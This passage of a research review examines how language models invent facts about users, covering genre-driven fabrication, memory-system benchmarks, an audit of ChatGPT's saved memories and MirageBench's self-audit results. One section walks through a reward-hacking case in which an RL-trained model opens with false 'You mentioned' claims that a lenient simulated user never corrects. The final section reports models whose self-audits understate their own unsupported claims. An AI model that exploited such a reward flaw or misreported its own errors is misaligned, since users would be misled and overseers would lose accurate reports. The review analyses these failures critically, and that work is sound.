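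Takano's résumé experiment comes closer to isolating a single demand, the one requirement in each advertisement that the candidate didn't meet. Takano also listed other plausible qualifications that the candidate lacked, some of which appeared in none of the advertisements. In one set of 60 rewrites under the ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 claimed the requested qualification 47% of the time, but added an average of only 0.35 qualifications per rewrite from the whole list of unrequested ones. Asking for a particular qualification evidently makes a model much more likely to invent it. With strict rules against invention, the rate for requested qualifications fell to 5%, though the advertisements hadn't changed.

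Genre and stereotype can also work together. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write reference letters for two 22-year-old students at the University of California, Los Angeles, given only each student's name, age, gender and university. Kelly's letter praised her teamwork and called her a well-liked member of the community, while Joseph's praised his leadership and called him a role model.

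The genre explains why both letters contain unfounded praise, and the students' genders probably explain why the praise differs. A judge that read only Joseph's letter would have little reason to call his leadership a stereotype and would probably label it fabricated. The pattern can be seen only by comparing letters for men and women, as Wan and colleagues did. MirageBench's labels may therefore understate the role of stereotypes in letters.

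### Training with a user who never objects

Sun and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback strengthens a model's tendency to supply whatever a genre normally requires. This is plausible, since a rater who sees only the finished letter will probably prefer a convincing one. But they tested finished models and didn't compare the same model before and after such training, so MirageBench can't confirm it.

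*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* gives a more specific example of how training could encourage false claims about users. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to ask about a user's preferences before a second model answered the user's question. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's more successful attempts more likely in future, with a language model playing the user. The questions that open with "You mentioned" and name a preference the user never stated came from a side experiment in which this simulated user was cooperative and added a sentence or two to each reply.

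In the published dialogue, the simulated user is a maker of stringed instruments from Kraków with a question about child psychiatry. He strongly prefers to have symptoms grouped into recognisable patterns and to take in the explanation at his own pace. The model asks about neither preference. It tells him that he mentioned knowing about complications of blood transfusions, and he replies that he isn't sure and will leave it to the assistant. Four of his five replies are about as uninformative as this, and he objects in none of them.

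A simulator like this can hide the fault in the following way:

1. The model asks a question with a false premise, for example that the user mentioned a preference for solving problems together.
2. The simulated user answers the question and ignores the premise. The study prints the prompt for a less talkative version of the simulator, which contains the user's character, a list of preferences and the current question. It has no transcript of earlier replies and no instruction to correct the assistant. If the cooperative version works the same way, it cannot tell that the assistant has misquoted it.
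3. After the questions, the second model writes its answer, and a judge scores how well that answer matches the user's real preferences. This score is the only reward, and it doesn't depend on whether the questions were truthful.
4. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those with above-average scores. Since the false opening costs nothing, training has no reason to remove it, and it becomes more common whenever it appears in a high-scoring attempt.
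5. A researcher who evaluates the model with the same simulator and the same score sees no complaints and no penalty.

A real person might well reply "I never said that", or stop answering. Either response would tend to lower the score and so discourage the habit during training.

The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits a flaw in how it is rewarded. They may be right, but one dialogue is weak evidence, and they don't report how often the behaviour occurs. Most of the false openings drew useless replies, so they may not have raised the score. A simpler possibility is that the model mistook the list of possible preferences in its prompt for things the user had said. The researchers don't show what Llama asked under the same conditions before training.

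Their main experiments used the less talkative simulator, and the published dialogue from that version contains no false openings. But in that version the model's turns were requests for ratings from 1 to 5 instead of conversation, so the difference could come from the question format.

There is broader evidence that simulated users are too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages when it played a customer, compared with 15.3% for real people. Simulated customers also used less accusatory language. The paper calls this an "easy mode" for the assistants being tested.

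A conversation can also reach the correct outcome, and so score well, even though the simulated user took a shortcut instead of behaving as intended. *ARGUS* (2026) found that the rate of these false positives was above 40% with existing simulators, even when the largest model tested played the user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that researchers nevertheless commonly train assistants with role-playing models of this kind.

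None of these three papers looked for invented statements about the user. A fairly simple direct test would be to give the simulator a transcript, tell it to object whenever the assistant misquotes it, and see whether the trained model still opens with "You mentioned".

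## How invented facts enter a stored memory: tests of memory systems

When an assistant tells a user "You mentioned" something the user never said, the user may not correct it, and the false statement stays in the conversation. Software that later turns the conversation into stored memories has to detect that the statement came from the assistant and that the user never confirmed it. If it fails, the false statement is stored in the user's profile.

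Researchers have tested for invented facts in *memory systems*, programs that developers attach to a language model so that it can keep information about a user between conversations. Mem0, Memobase, MemOS, Supermemory and Zep are examples.

### Where an invention can enter

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a memory system into four stages, and errors can occur at each.

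1. The system extracts facts from a conversation and writes them down as separate entries. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user replies with thanks and names Linda and Joseph, but the system stores Mark.
2. It updates older entries when the user's circumstances change. A user says that their health has worsened to "poor", and the system keeps an entry that says it improved to "good".
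3. It retrieves the entries that seem relevant to a new request. This stage mostly copies existing text, so it rarely invents anything, but it can leave out an entry that the answer depends on. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard*, give the example of a user who asks whether to take ibuprofen for a headache. The system finds an entry about a friend whom ibuprofen helped and misses one that says the drug can trigger symptoms in people with asthma.
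4. The model answers, using whatever the system retrieved. Barbara has told the assistant that she is now a senior researcher, and the answer gives her title as lead research scientist.

Each stage of a memory system uses the output of the previous one, so a false entry from the first stage can reach the answer even if the later stages work correctly. Most earlier tests scored only the final answer, which made it hard to tell where an error started. HaluMem also checks what each system has stored after each conversation.

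### False statements that the user leaves uncorrected

HaluMem has 20 simulated users whose jobs, health and tastes change over the years. Their conversations come with about 15,000 reference memories, the facts a good system should store. In the medium set, each user's conversations total about 160,000 tokens. The long set adds unrelated material, such as maths problems and general-knowledge questions, to bring the total to about a million tokens per user. Human annotators checked more than half of the medium set's conversations and judged 95.7% of the sampled memories and test questions correct.

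The conversations also contain 2,648 distractors. These are false details, similar to true ones, that the assistant mentions as if it remembered them. The user neither confirms nor denies them, and a system passes if it doesn't store them:

false-memory resistance = distractors ignored ÷ all distractors

The table below shows this figure alongside recall, the share of reference memories that the system stored correctly. Mem0-Graph is a version of Mem0 that also records how entries relate to each other. Zep is not in the table because its interface couldn't list everything it had stored from a given conversation.

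| System | Recall, medium set (%) | Distractors ignored, medium set (%) | Recall, long set (%) | Distractors ignored, long set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 56.8 | 3.2 | 87.7 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 55.7 | 2.2 | 88.4 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 80.8 | 6.2 | 85.4 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 51.8 | 53.0 | 36.9 |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 44.9 | 81.9 | 28.9 |

Resistance is a misleading score on its own, because a system that stored nothing would get a perfect one. Mem0 ignored 87.7% of the false details in the long set, compared with 56.8% in the medium set, but it also missed almost all of the true ones. It stored only 2,433 entries from the long set, compared with 16,291 from the medium set, although the long set contains all the same facts about the users.

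A more useful test is whether a system is more likely to store a true detail than a false one. A system that saved details at random, regardless of who said them, would store the same share of each, so its recall and resistance would add up to about 100%. On the medium set, Mem0's add up to 99.7%, because it stored 42.9% of the true details and 43.2% of the false ones. Memobase and Supermemory did slightly worse than random saving, and only MemOS did clearly better, storing 74.1% of the true details and 55.1% of the false ones. The pattern is the same on the long set.

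This comparison is rough because partial matches may count differently for true and false details, but it suggests that whether the user had confirmed a detail had little effect on whether most of these systems stored it.

Several of the researchers work at MemTensor, which develops MemOS, so the good result for MemOS calls for some caution. However, they also report that MemOS had the lowest resistance of any system they scored, which they attribute to its tendency to extract too much without filtering out distractions.

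### Why an inaccurate entry may not be an invention

HaluMem also scores the accuracy of everything a system stores, not just its handling of the distractors. On the medium set, Mem0, MemOS and Supermemory score around 60%, and Memobase scores 32.3%. Because of how HaluMem scores accuracy, the remaining 39% for Mem0 is not the share of its entries that are invented.

GPT-4o judges each entry, giving full credit if the conversation or the reference memories support every detail, half credit if they support only some, and none if they support nothing in it. Mem0 lost 39.1% of the available credit. The share of its entries with at least one unsupported detail could therefore be anywhere from 39%, if none of those entries had any support, to 78%, if all of them were partly supported. The share with no support at all could be anywhere from zero to 39%.

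Bad details also include more than invented ones. The judge deducts credit for contradictions, such as a wrong date for a real event. It accepts only what the conversation states or implies, so it might reject some claims that would count as reasonable inferences in MirageBench. But the instructions treat the whole conversation as evidence and don't exclude what the assistant said, so a false detail the assistant introduced could pass as supported. This is a good reason to have a separate test for distractors.

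The published totals show that these systems were fairly reliable on the facts they were supposed to record, and that most of their errors were in entries about other things. Mem0's entries earned 86.3% of the available credit when the reference memories covered the same facts. Its overall score was only 60.9%, so its other 5,735 entries must have earned only about 14%. The same calculation gives 14% for MemOS, 11% for Supermemory and 4% for Memobase. Some of these extra entries may have been true facts from earlier conversations, which the judge would not have seen.

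Ha and colleagues have since reported much better scores with MemGuard, their own memory system. It stores lasting facts, single events and rules of behaviour separately, so that one friend's good experience with ibuprofen doesn't become a general fact. On HaluMem's medium set, it reached 90.5% recall and 89.5% accuracy.

These figures come from a different underlying model and a different judge, GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. When the researchers used GPT-4o on a fifth of the data, accuracy was 74.5%, still well above the older systems. They didn't report false-memory resistance, which would be the most useful figure here. MemGuard stores nearly everything it should, but so does MemOS, which also stored much of what it shouldn't. MemGuard checks its entries before saving them, but only to find facts that the first pass missed, not entries that lack support.

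### Passing remarks and lost conditions

A memory entry can also be wrong when it is based only on what the user said. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests how models record a passing remark. The user makes a remark related to anxiety, numbers or forms during an ordinary chat, such as one about organising a garage or planning a dinner menu, and the model then writes its own memory notes. Three of the five models mentioned the subject of the remark in all of their notes, a fourth in 99% and the fifth in 78%. When the chat didn't include the remark, the subject appeared in at most 5% of notes.

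The paper concludes that models universally turn a passing remark into a stored trait. The measure is slightly too broad to support that, because it would also count a note that accurately recorded the remark as something the user said once. The effect on later behaviour was also much smaller than the effect on the notes. The researchers asked a new question and checked whether the answer left out important information. DeepSeek's model left information out eight percentage points more often than it did after the same chat without the remark. For the other four models the difference was three or four points, which the paper doesn't treat as clear evidence.

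*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies a related fault, in which the system keeps a fact but drops the condition attached to it. The study gave four memory systems short essays about invented people and pets. In one essay, a Captain Aurelio recites a naval proverb only when someone offers him a cup of black tea. The stored entries describe the ritual but leave out the rule about the tea. When a question describes people offering him biscuits but no drink, the model answers that he might recite the proverb.

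Over-compression can turn a grounded claim into an unsupported one without any guessing. The essay supports "recites a proverb when someone offers him tea" but not "recites a proverb" as a general habit. In a harder version of the test, which spreads the rule over three sentences, every system over-compressed the essays.

Garg and colleagues also tried storing each conversation word for word, which removes summary errors. This worked best on the tests of conditional facts. It did worst when an answer required several facts from different conversations, because nothing linked them, and it put much more text into the prompt than most of the other systems did. Using a stronger model inside the memory system mostly didn't help and sometimes made the results worse, since stronger models can write long entries that clutter the prompt.

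### How quickly a profile grows

MirageBench includes a small pilot study in which a model repeatedly updates the same profile. The model begins with the usual three revealed facts. In each of eight rounds, it receives its current memory and a new message from the user, and writes an updated memory. Sun and colleagues then average the number of inferred attributes over two invented users.

| Model | Attributes after round 1 | Attributes after round 8 | Removed per round (%) |
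|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18.5 | 125.0 | 0.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 16.5 | 121.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5 | 104.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 19.0 | 102.5 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.0 | 82.0 | 2.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.0 | 75.0 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.5 | 60.0 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.0 | 53.5 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 50.5 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5 | 27.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.5 | 23.5 | 70.4 |
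| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.5 | 15.0 | 81.6 |

GPT-5.5 added about 15 attributes for every new message. The five models whose profiles grew fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% of their entries per round. Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. In their example, GPT-5.5 inferred in round 2 that a user had an "urban professional lifestyle". It kept that entry even after the user described, in round 7, visiting a big city "for the first time for fun".

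The example is not decisive, because someone on their first leisure trip to a city may have been there before for work. The prompt also told the models not to remove an entry unless the new message directly contradicted it, so GPT-5.5 could defensibly keep this one. Sun and colleagues chose that instruction to imitate real products, which tend to retain what they store, and they acknowledge that it makes the memory more likely to grow. The memory's section for predictions about the user also makes growth more likely, because it encourages the model to speculate.

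More importantly, the pilot counts attributes, not errors. The outside judge that labelled the claims in MirageBench's main test didn't label these attributes, so the table doesn't show how many of GPT-5.5's 125 were unsupported. A good profile should grow anyway, because the user reveals something new in every round. With only two users and eight messages each, there may also have been few contradictions for a model to notice.

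The differences between models are better evidence, because all 12 had the same instruction. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o mini both removed hardly anything, but GPT-4o mini's profile reached only 27 attributes, so GPT-5.5's profile must be long mostly because it adds so much. The high removal rates at the bottom of the table probably don't show careful correction. An entry counts as removed if it is missing from the next version, and Sun and colleagues found that the changes looked like rewording and reorganisation.

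GPT-5.5 had one of the lower over-inference rates on MirageBench's main test but built the longest profile. If, hypothetically, a tenth of its entries were unsupported, the profile would contain a dozen invented facts after eight messages.

### From a stored error to later answers

*How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that stored text can affect answers on quite different subjects. The researchers simulated users who sent 100 ordinary questions, with prejudiced remarks about social groups added to some of them. At intervals, the researchers asked the model to rate people who differed only in their group, for example by estimating a suitable salary, and measured how much the average ratings differed between groups.

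When all the remarks concerned one kind of prejudice, such as prejudice against poor people, bias of other kinds rose in 70.2% of the comparisons. About half would show a rise by chance, because an increase of any size counted. The effect also depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed over the 100 questions, while several open models drifted considerably. The researchers deliberately planted prejudice about groups, so the study can't show how far an invented fact about the user would spread.

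MemFail has a more direct example of an entry being used where it doesn't belong. Garg and colleagues asked about people who weren't in the relevant essay, so the correct response was that the assistant had no information. As the system retrieved more entries, the model sometimes replied that it didn't remember the person and then based its answer on someone else's habits. All four systems did well on this task overall, and Garg and colleagues attribute the errors to the answering model because the entries themselves were correct.

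Ha and colleagues tried to trace such errors to their source in LoCoMo, a set of long conversations with test questions. When a model answered a question that the conversations gave it no basis to answer, they attributed 97.7% of the errors to the writing of the memory. When the conversations did contain the answer but the model got it wrong, the most common cause was retrieval, at 63.8%. The method assigns each error to the earliest stage that failed, so it attributes the whole error to an unsupported entry even if a more careful model would have ignored that entry when answering. The 97.7% is still high enough to suggest that invented facts are best stopped before the system saves them.

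Keeping false entries out is not enough to prevent false answers, though. In HaluMem's final test, GPT-4o answered questions about the users from each system's stored memories. Memobase, which had ignored the most distractors on the medium set, led to the highest share of answers with false information, at 30.0%. The share was lowest for MemOS, at 15.2%, although it had ignored the fewest distractors. MemGuard's share was 16.3%, despite its far more accurate entries.

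The likely reason is Memobase's low recall, as it had stored only about one in seven of the facts it needed. The prompt also called for a short, specific answer but gave no instructions for when the memory didn't contain one, which probably encouraged GPT-4o to guess.

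## What deployed assistants store about real people

HaluMem and similar tests use scripted conversations, so researchers know in advance which facts a good memory system should save. No such list exists for a real person's chats, but researchers can obtain the chats and the memories an assistant wrote from them, and compare the two.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the entries ChatGPT had stored about real people and found weak or no support for 9% of them. This is far below MirageBench's average of 41.6%, but most of the gap arises because the two studies counted different things and gave the models different tasks.

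### An audit of saved memories

European data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, paid 300 users to request their ChatGPT histories and donate them. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The researchers collected the histories between July 2025 and January 2026, and the oldest chats date from December 2022. Donors had most of these conversations without expecting a researcher to read them, so the data should be closer to ordinary use than a laboratory test.

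Dash and colleagues studied 80 of these donors. Nearly three quarters were men, two thirds were under 35, and almost all lived in Europe or the United States. When ChatGPT saves a memory, it calls an internal tool named "bio", and the exported chat includes a record of the call. The researchers found 2,050 of these entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 donors, an average of about 32 each, though some people may since have deleted a few.

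To find out whether users had asked for each save, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for terms such as "remember", "store", "save" and "forget". Only 84 messages (4%) contained an explicit request, so ChatGPT saved 96% of the entries without a detected request. This crude search could miss phrases such as "keep this in mind", and the terms listed in the paper are all English, although 30 of the 65 people mainly used another language. But the true share of requests would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that ChatGPT usually saved entries without being asked.

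A plain statement could be enough for ChatGPT to save a memory, although OpenAI describes saved memories as relying on strong cues. Dash and colleagues show a user writing "I prefer work life balance" and ChatGPT saving that preference straight away.

Many of the entries concern matters that only the user could confirm. The researchers used GPT-4o to label the entries, and it classified 52% as describing a mental state, most often a wish or preference. One example is that the user fears failure, especially when making major career decisions. GPT-4o also labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data, and 7% as containing especially sensitive data, such as health information. The labels for personal data are less reliable, since human annotators agreed with them only 74% of the time. Dash and colleagues don't report whether the psychological or sensitive entries had weaker support than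 the rest.

### How well the users' words supported the entries

GPT-4o also rated how well each entry followed from what the user had written. For the main result, the evidence consisted of the user's messages in that conversation and the memories ChatGPT had already saved about them. ChatGPT's replies did not count.

| Rating | Share of entries | What the user wrote | What ChatGPT stored |
|---|---|---|---|
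| 5 or 4: directly stated or paraphrased | 77% | A request for help with questions to ask at a job interview | The user is preparing for a job interview |
| 3: logically inferred | 14% | A request for cheap meals that would give more energy | The user wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet |
| 2: weakly supported | 5% | "Give me bands like Nirvana" | "User likes Nirvana." |
| 1: unsupported or contradicted | 4% | A request for a cover letter, with a file attached | The user's name |

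The bottom two rows total 9%, or about 185 doubtful entries. That averages nearly three per person with stored memories, though the paper doesn't report how evenly they were spread.

Some of these entries are less doubtful than they look. For example, GPT-4o rated the cover letter entry from a single message, without the attached file. If the file was a résumé, ChatGPT probably read the user's name there. Dash and colleagues checked entries by hand and found that unseen files explained some of the low ratings, but they don't say how many. Two of them rated a sample of 50 entries, ten for each score, and agreed with GPT-4o 93.7% of the time. This suggests that GPT-4o's ratings were reasonable given the evidence it had, but it doesn't correct for the missing files.

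The Nirvana entry is a fairer, though mild, example of over-inference. Most people who ask for bands like Nirvana do like Nirvana, but someone making a playlist for a friend might not. Once ChatGPT has stored the preference, the entry doesn't show that it came from a single request. A more cautious entry would record that the user once asked for bands like Nirvana.

In another entry, a user asked for a more interesting occupation for someone, apparently a fictional character, who had been a travel writer and photographer. ChatGPT stored that the character was now a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The user's message doesn't mention that job, so ChatGPT had probably suggested it and recorded its own suggestion as settled. Other assistants do this too. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), two personal agents stored proposals that users had never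 acknowledged, and recorded 86% to 100% of them as confirmed information.

### The claim that 84% of memories are grounded

Dash and colleagues also measured word overlap. For each memory, they calculated the share of its words that also appeared in the text they were comparing it with, and the average share was 84%. In the audit's abstract, they describe this more reassuring result as 84% of the memories being directly grounded in the user's context, but an average word overlap of 84% doesn't mean that 84% of the memories had support.

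An entry can overlap completely with the comparison text and still be a guess. "User likes Nirvana" shares only the word "Nirvana" with the request for similar bands. But the comparison text also includes ChatGPT's earlier memories, which typically begin with "User" and often describe what the user likes. If "User" and "likes" both appear there, the overlap reaches 100%, although GPT-4o rated the entry as weakly supported. The measure can also score a faithful paraphrase too low, because it counts only matching words.

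The overlap depends heavily on how much text the researchers included:

| Text compared with the entry | Average word overlap (%) | Average support rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The user's latest message | 47 | 3.40 |
| All the user's messages so far in the conversation | 63 | 4.11 |
| The same, plus earlier memories from that conversation | 70 | 4.11 |
| The same, plus memories from all past conversations | 84 | 4.25 |

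The rise from 63% to 84% comes from adding text that ChatGPT wrote. Some of this text is legitimate evidence, since an old memory may preserve something the user said months before. But a fabricated memory can also count as evidence for a later fabrication. If ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana" after the playlist request and later added that the user enjoys 1990s rock, the first entry would support the second.

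The 9% figure has the same weakness, because GPT-4o also saw the earlier memories when it gave those ratings. The effect seems small, however, since adding all the earlier memories raised the average rating only from 4.11 to 4.25, and some of that increase must reflect real statements from past chats. Without those memories, the share of doubtful entries might be somewhat above 9%, while access to the missing files would lower it. The 77% that GPT-4o rated as stated or paraphrased is a better summary of direct support than the 84%.

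### Why 9% and 41.6% can both be right

MirageBench's average rate is more than four times the audit's. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | ChatGPT audit | MirageBench |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 65 real people with saved memories | 150 invented people |
| What the researchers counted | Entries written to memory | Claims about the user in an answer |
| Evidence about the user | Messages from the conversation and earlier memories | Three revealed facts |
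| What the user wanted | Whatever they normally used ChatGPT for | One of six personalised tasks, such as a description of their home |
| The user's request | Counts as evidence | Doesn't count as evidence |
| What counts as unsupported | A rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 | A stereotype or fabricated claim |
| Unsupported share | 9% | 41.6% |

The most important difference is probably that a memory system doesn't have to save anything. Even in the conversations where ChatGPT saved something, it wrote only one entry for every 11 user messages. The profiles that a model compiled from people's own posts, a task that also let it leave things out, had a similar rate of about 12%.

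Whether requests count as evidence also matters a good deal, because most of what people write to ChatGPT is requests. GPT-4o, unlike MirageBench's judge, counted them. It gave the entry about the job interview a 4 because the user had asked for help with an interview.

The rating scales also differ. A claim based on what is typical of a group could receive a 2 or a 3 in the audit, depending on how plausible GPT-4o judged it. But moving the boundary between supported and unsupported doesn't remove the gap. If every entry that went beyond restating the user's words counted as unsupported, the audit's rate would be 23%, compared with an equivalent figure of 74.1% in MirageBench. If only the lowest category counted, the rates would be 4% and 31.1%. The units differ too, because GPT-4o gave each entry a single rating, even if it contained several claims, while MirageBench's judge labelled each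 claim separately.

The same assistant could therefore have a fairly accurate memory and still invent many details when it writes a letter. An average MirageBench answer contains five or six unsupported claims, about twice the number of doubtful entries ChatGPT saved per donor over their whole histories. But a doubtful entry can do more damage because the assistant may reuse it in any number of later chats.

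Neither study shows how often assistants are wrong about real people. MirageBench includes no real users. Dash and colleagues compared entries with what the donors had written, but didn't ask the donors whether the entries were true. They also didn't check ChatGPT's replies to these donors for invented claims or trace whether a doubtful entry changed any later answer.

### Asking people whether the inferences are true

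Monteiro and colleagues built a tool called the Reflective Layer, which shows people what a language model might infer from their ChatGPT history, and tested it with 18 regular users in the United States.

The tool reads up to four of a person's messages from each of up to 100 of their most recent conversations. A small model, GPT-4.1 Mini, extracts factual observations from the messages. A stronger one, GPT-5.1 Chat, then draws inferences that go beyond those observations and scores each for confidence and sensitivity. The user can trace every inference to the messages behind it. From an average of 208 messages per person, the tool produced 411 inferences.

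Each participant rated 12 of these inferences. They chose six that stood out, one from each category, such as relationships or goals, and the tool added the most sensitive remaining inference from each category. One participant was missing an inference, leaving 215 in total. Participants rated 77.2% of them as accurate and were neutral about 7.0%, so they considered roughly 16% inaccurate.

This 16% is not an error rate for ChatGPT's memory, because the inferences came from the researchers' own tool, which was designed to go beyond what users had said. The 215 inferences were also a small, deliberately unusual selection from the 7,395 it generated. Striking or sensitive inferences may be wrong more or less often than dull ones, and the study can't show which.

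On a five-point scale, the 18 participants averaged 4.33 for feeling interested and 1.67 for feeling upset, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Participants rated 15 inferences as accurate but uncomfortable, including one that used legal records to suggest something about a participant's gender identity. They rated another 22 as both inaccurate and uncomfortable.

Several of the wrong inferences came from text that people had given ChatGPT for a particular task. One participant had pasted in the description of a job they were applying for, and ChatGPT treated a detail from it as a fact about them. Another had brainstormed ideas for a class on acting for business, and ChatGPT inferred that acting was an interest of theirs. It gave a third participant somebody else's name because of unrelated content in the chats.

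In another case, the tool inferred a habit from a single request. The participant had asked only once and wanted to reply directly to the inference to say it was wrong. Others said they wanted to correct or remove such claims, or at least control who could use them. When inferences were accurate but private, participants more often wanted to restrict their use.

### Whether users can catch the errors

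Users are the best available check on whether a claim about them is true, because they know things no outside judge can look up, but they are less useful for finding out whether any evidence supported it. One of the paper's examples is the inference that someone who works as a software engineer at Google probably earns $180,000 to $250,000. An engineer who earns $200,000 would call this accurate, even though it is based on typical pay at large technology companies.

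Some claims are also hard for users to confirm. One participant said the tool had revealed patterns in his life that he hadn't noticed when he looked through his chat logs. He may well have been right to recognise himself in them. But a person who learns something new about their personality from a model has no independent memory to check it against, so they might also rate a plausible invention as highly accurate.

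A user has time to review only a limited number of claims. Participants had 30 minutes for the survey, mostly for rating 12 inferences. At that pace, rating 411 would take about 17 hours. They answered nine questions about each inference, so a true-or-false check would be much faster, but at ten seconds each, checking all 411 would still take more than an hour. The average person in the ChatGPT audit had about 32 saved memories, and could read them in a few minutes and delete the three doubtful ones if they knew where to look.

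Some users interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) did not know that tools for managing memories existed. Participants also had particular trouble managing information that they had never provided but the model had inferred.

An invented fact can also affect an answer without appearing in it. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* gives the example of a parent who asks about ADHD symptoms in their child and, weeks later, asks for productivity advice. The chatbot bases its suggestions on attention difficulties it assumes the parent has. The parent might find the advice slightly odd, but would see no statement to correct. Both this example and Google's story of the parent at the golf course whom the assistant takes for a golfer are illustrations, not documented cases.

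The article's main real case involves a different problem, in which the chatbot stored a true fact but built speculative explanations on it. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told a chatbot about his divorce, and it then connected the divorce to his busy schedule and to a bad day at work. He noticed because it kept mentioning the divorce (he said it "wouldn't let go of it"), and he told it to stop.

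Google likewise suggests that users correct its assistant by telling it, for instance, that they don't like golf. But Venkatachary lists overlooked corrections among the system's known faults. In his example, a user says they don't usually eat steak, and a week later the assistant recommends a steakhouse. User review can catch some errors, especially in a short list of plainly worded entries with links to their sources. But it can't be the only check on a system that draws hundreds of conclusions and doesn't show users all of them.

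### What has changed in ChatGPT since the audit

The audit covers entries that ChatGPT wrote with the bio tool during a conversation. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that produces a different kind of memory. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes it as "insights" that ChatGPT gathers to improve later conversations. Some of the donated chats date from after this change, but the researchers searched only for calls to the bio tool, so their 9% excludes these insights, even for people who had both kinds of memory.

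According to OpenAI, the June 2026 system continually updates a broad summary of the user, while the older one keeps a list of separate items. Some users can still switch back to the list, so the audit remains relevant to them.

The new version gives users more ways to intervene. They can correct the summary by typing into it or by highlighting a passage to change. They can also select an option that tells ChatGPT not to mention something again, though this does not delete the original chat. A "Sources" panel may show which chats, files or emails contributed to an answer. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details and that the panel may not show everything that shaped a response.

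The new system may invent more than the old one, or less. A process that analyses many chats together can detect that a user asked about Nirvana only once, and it can drop a mistaken entry when later chats contradict it. But combining chats also gives a model more chances to infer things nobody stated. Repeating the audit would also be harder, because a sentence in a summary may not come from a single message that researchers could check.

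OpenAI's published tests don't settle the question because none of them counts invented entries. They measure whether ChatGPT recalls useful facts, follows the user's preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that between 2025 and 2026, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. A system could remember a user's camera, diet and travel dates perfectly, and score well, even if its summary also included a few hobbies the user never had.

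## Whether a model's audit of its own answer finds the inventions

The cheapest way for a company to count the invented facts in its assistant's memory is to have the assistant count them. The model is already running and has the user's words in its prompt, and no outsider needs to read private chats. MirageBench tests this approach with a self-audit, in which each of the 12 models labels the claims in its own answers.

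Sun and colleagues report that models' audits of their own answers are a poor way to compare models, because the models that report the fewest unsupported claims tend to make the most. They call this the *Self-Monitoring Inversion*. They also report that a model's audit is a fairly good guide to which of its own answers are worst. The evidence for both findings is weaker than it seems, but a developer would still be unwise to choose a model by its self-reported rate of unsupported claims.

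### What the prompts ask

The audit prompt shows the model its finished answer, the three facts and the user's request. MirageBench doesn't revise the answer after the audit, so it doesn't show whether deleting the flagged claims would produce a better dating profile or a cleaner memory.

The judge and the self-audit use the same facts and labels, but the self-audit prompt omits the judge's rule that the user's request is not evidence. A model could therefore fairly accept "planning a weekend trip" as a reasonable inference after a request for a weekend itinerary. This difference should make self-reported rates lower than the judge's, but it can't be the main influence, because seven of the 12 models report a higher rate than the judge does.

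### Comparing models

The table below ranks the models from the lowest rate to the highest, once by their own audits and once by the judge's labels.

| Model | Self-reported rate (%) | Judged rate (%) | Rank by self-report | Rank by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 48.7 | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1 | 45.1 | 2 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.0 | 44.6 | 3 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.8 | 45.4 | 4 | 11 |
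| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1 | 41.1 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6 | 35.4 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2 | 35.1 | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 45.4 | 44.5 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4 | 38.5 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 49.0 | 37.6 | 10 | 3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 49.6 | 40.2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2 | 43.1 | 12 | 7 |

The models' mean self-reported rate of unsupported claims is 40.1%, close to the judge's 41.6%. But the self-reported rates spread over 45 points, while the judged rates all lie within 14 points of each other. Models evidently differ much more in how they label their claims than in how often they make unsupported ones.

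To summarise the table in one number, Sun and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on the two lists and ignores the distances between them. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

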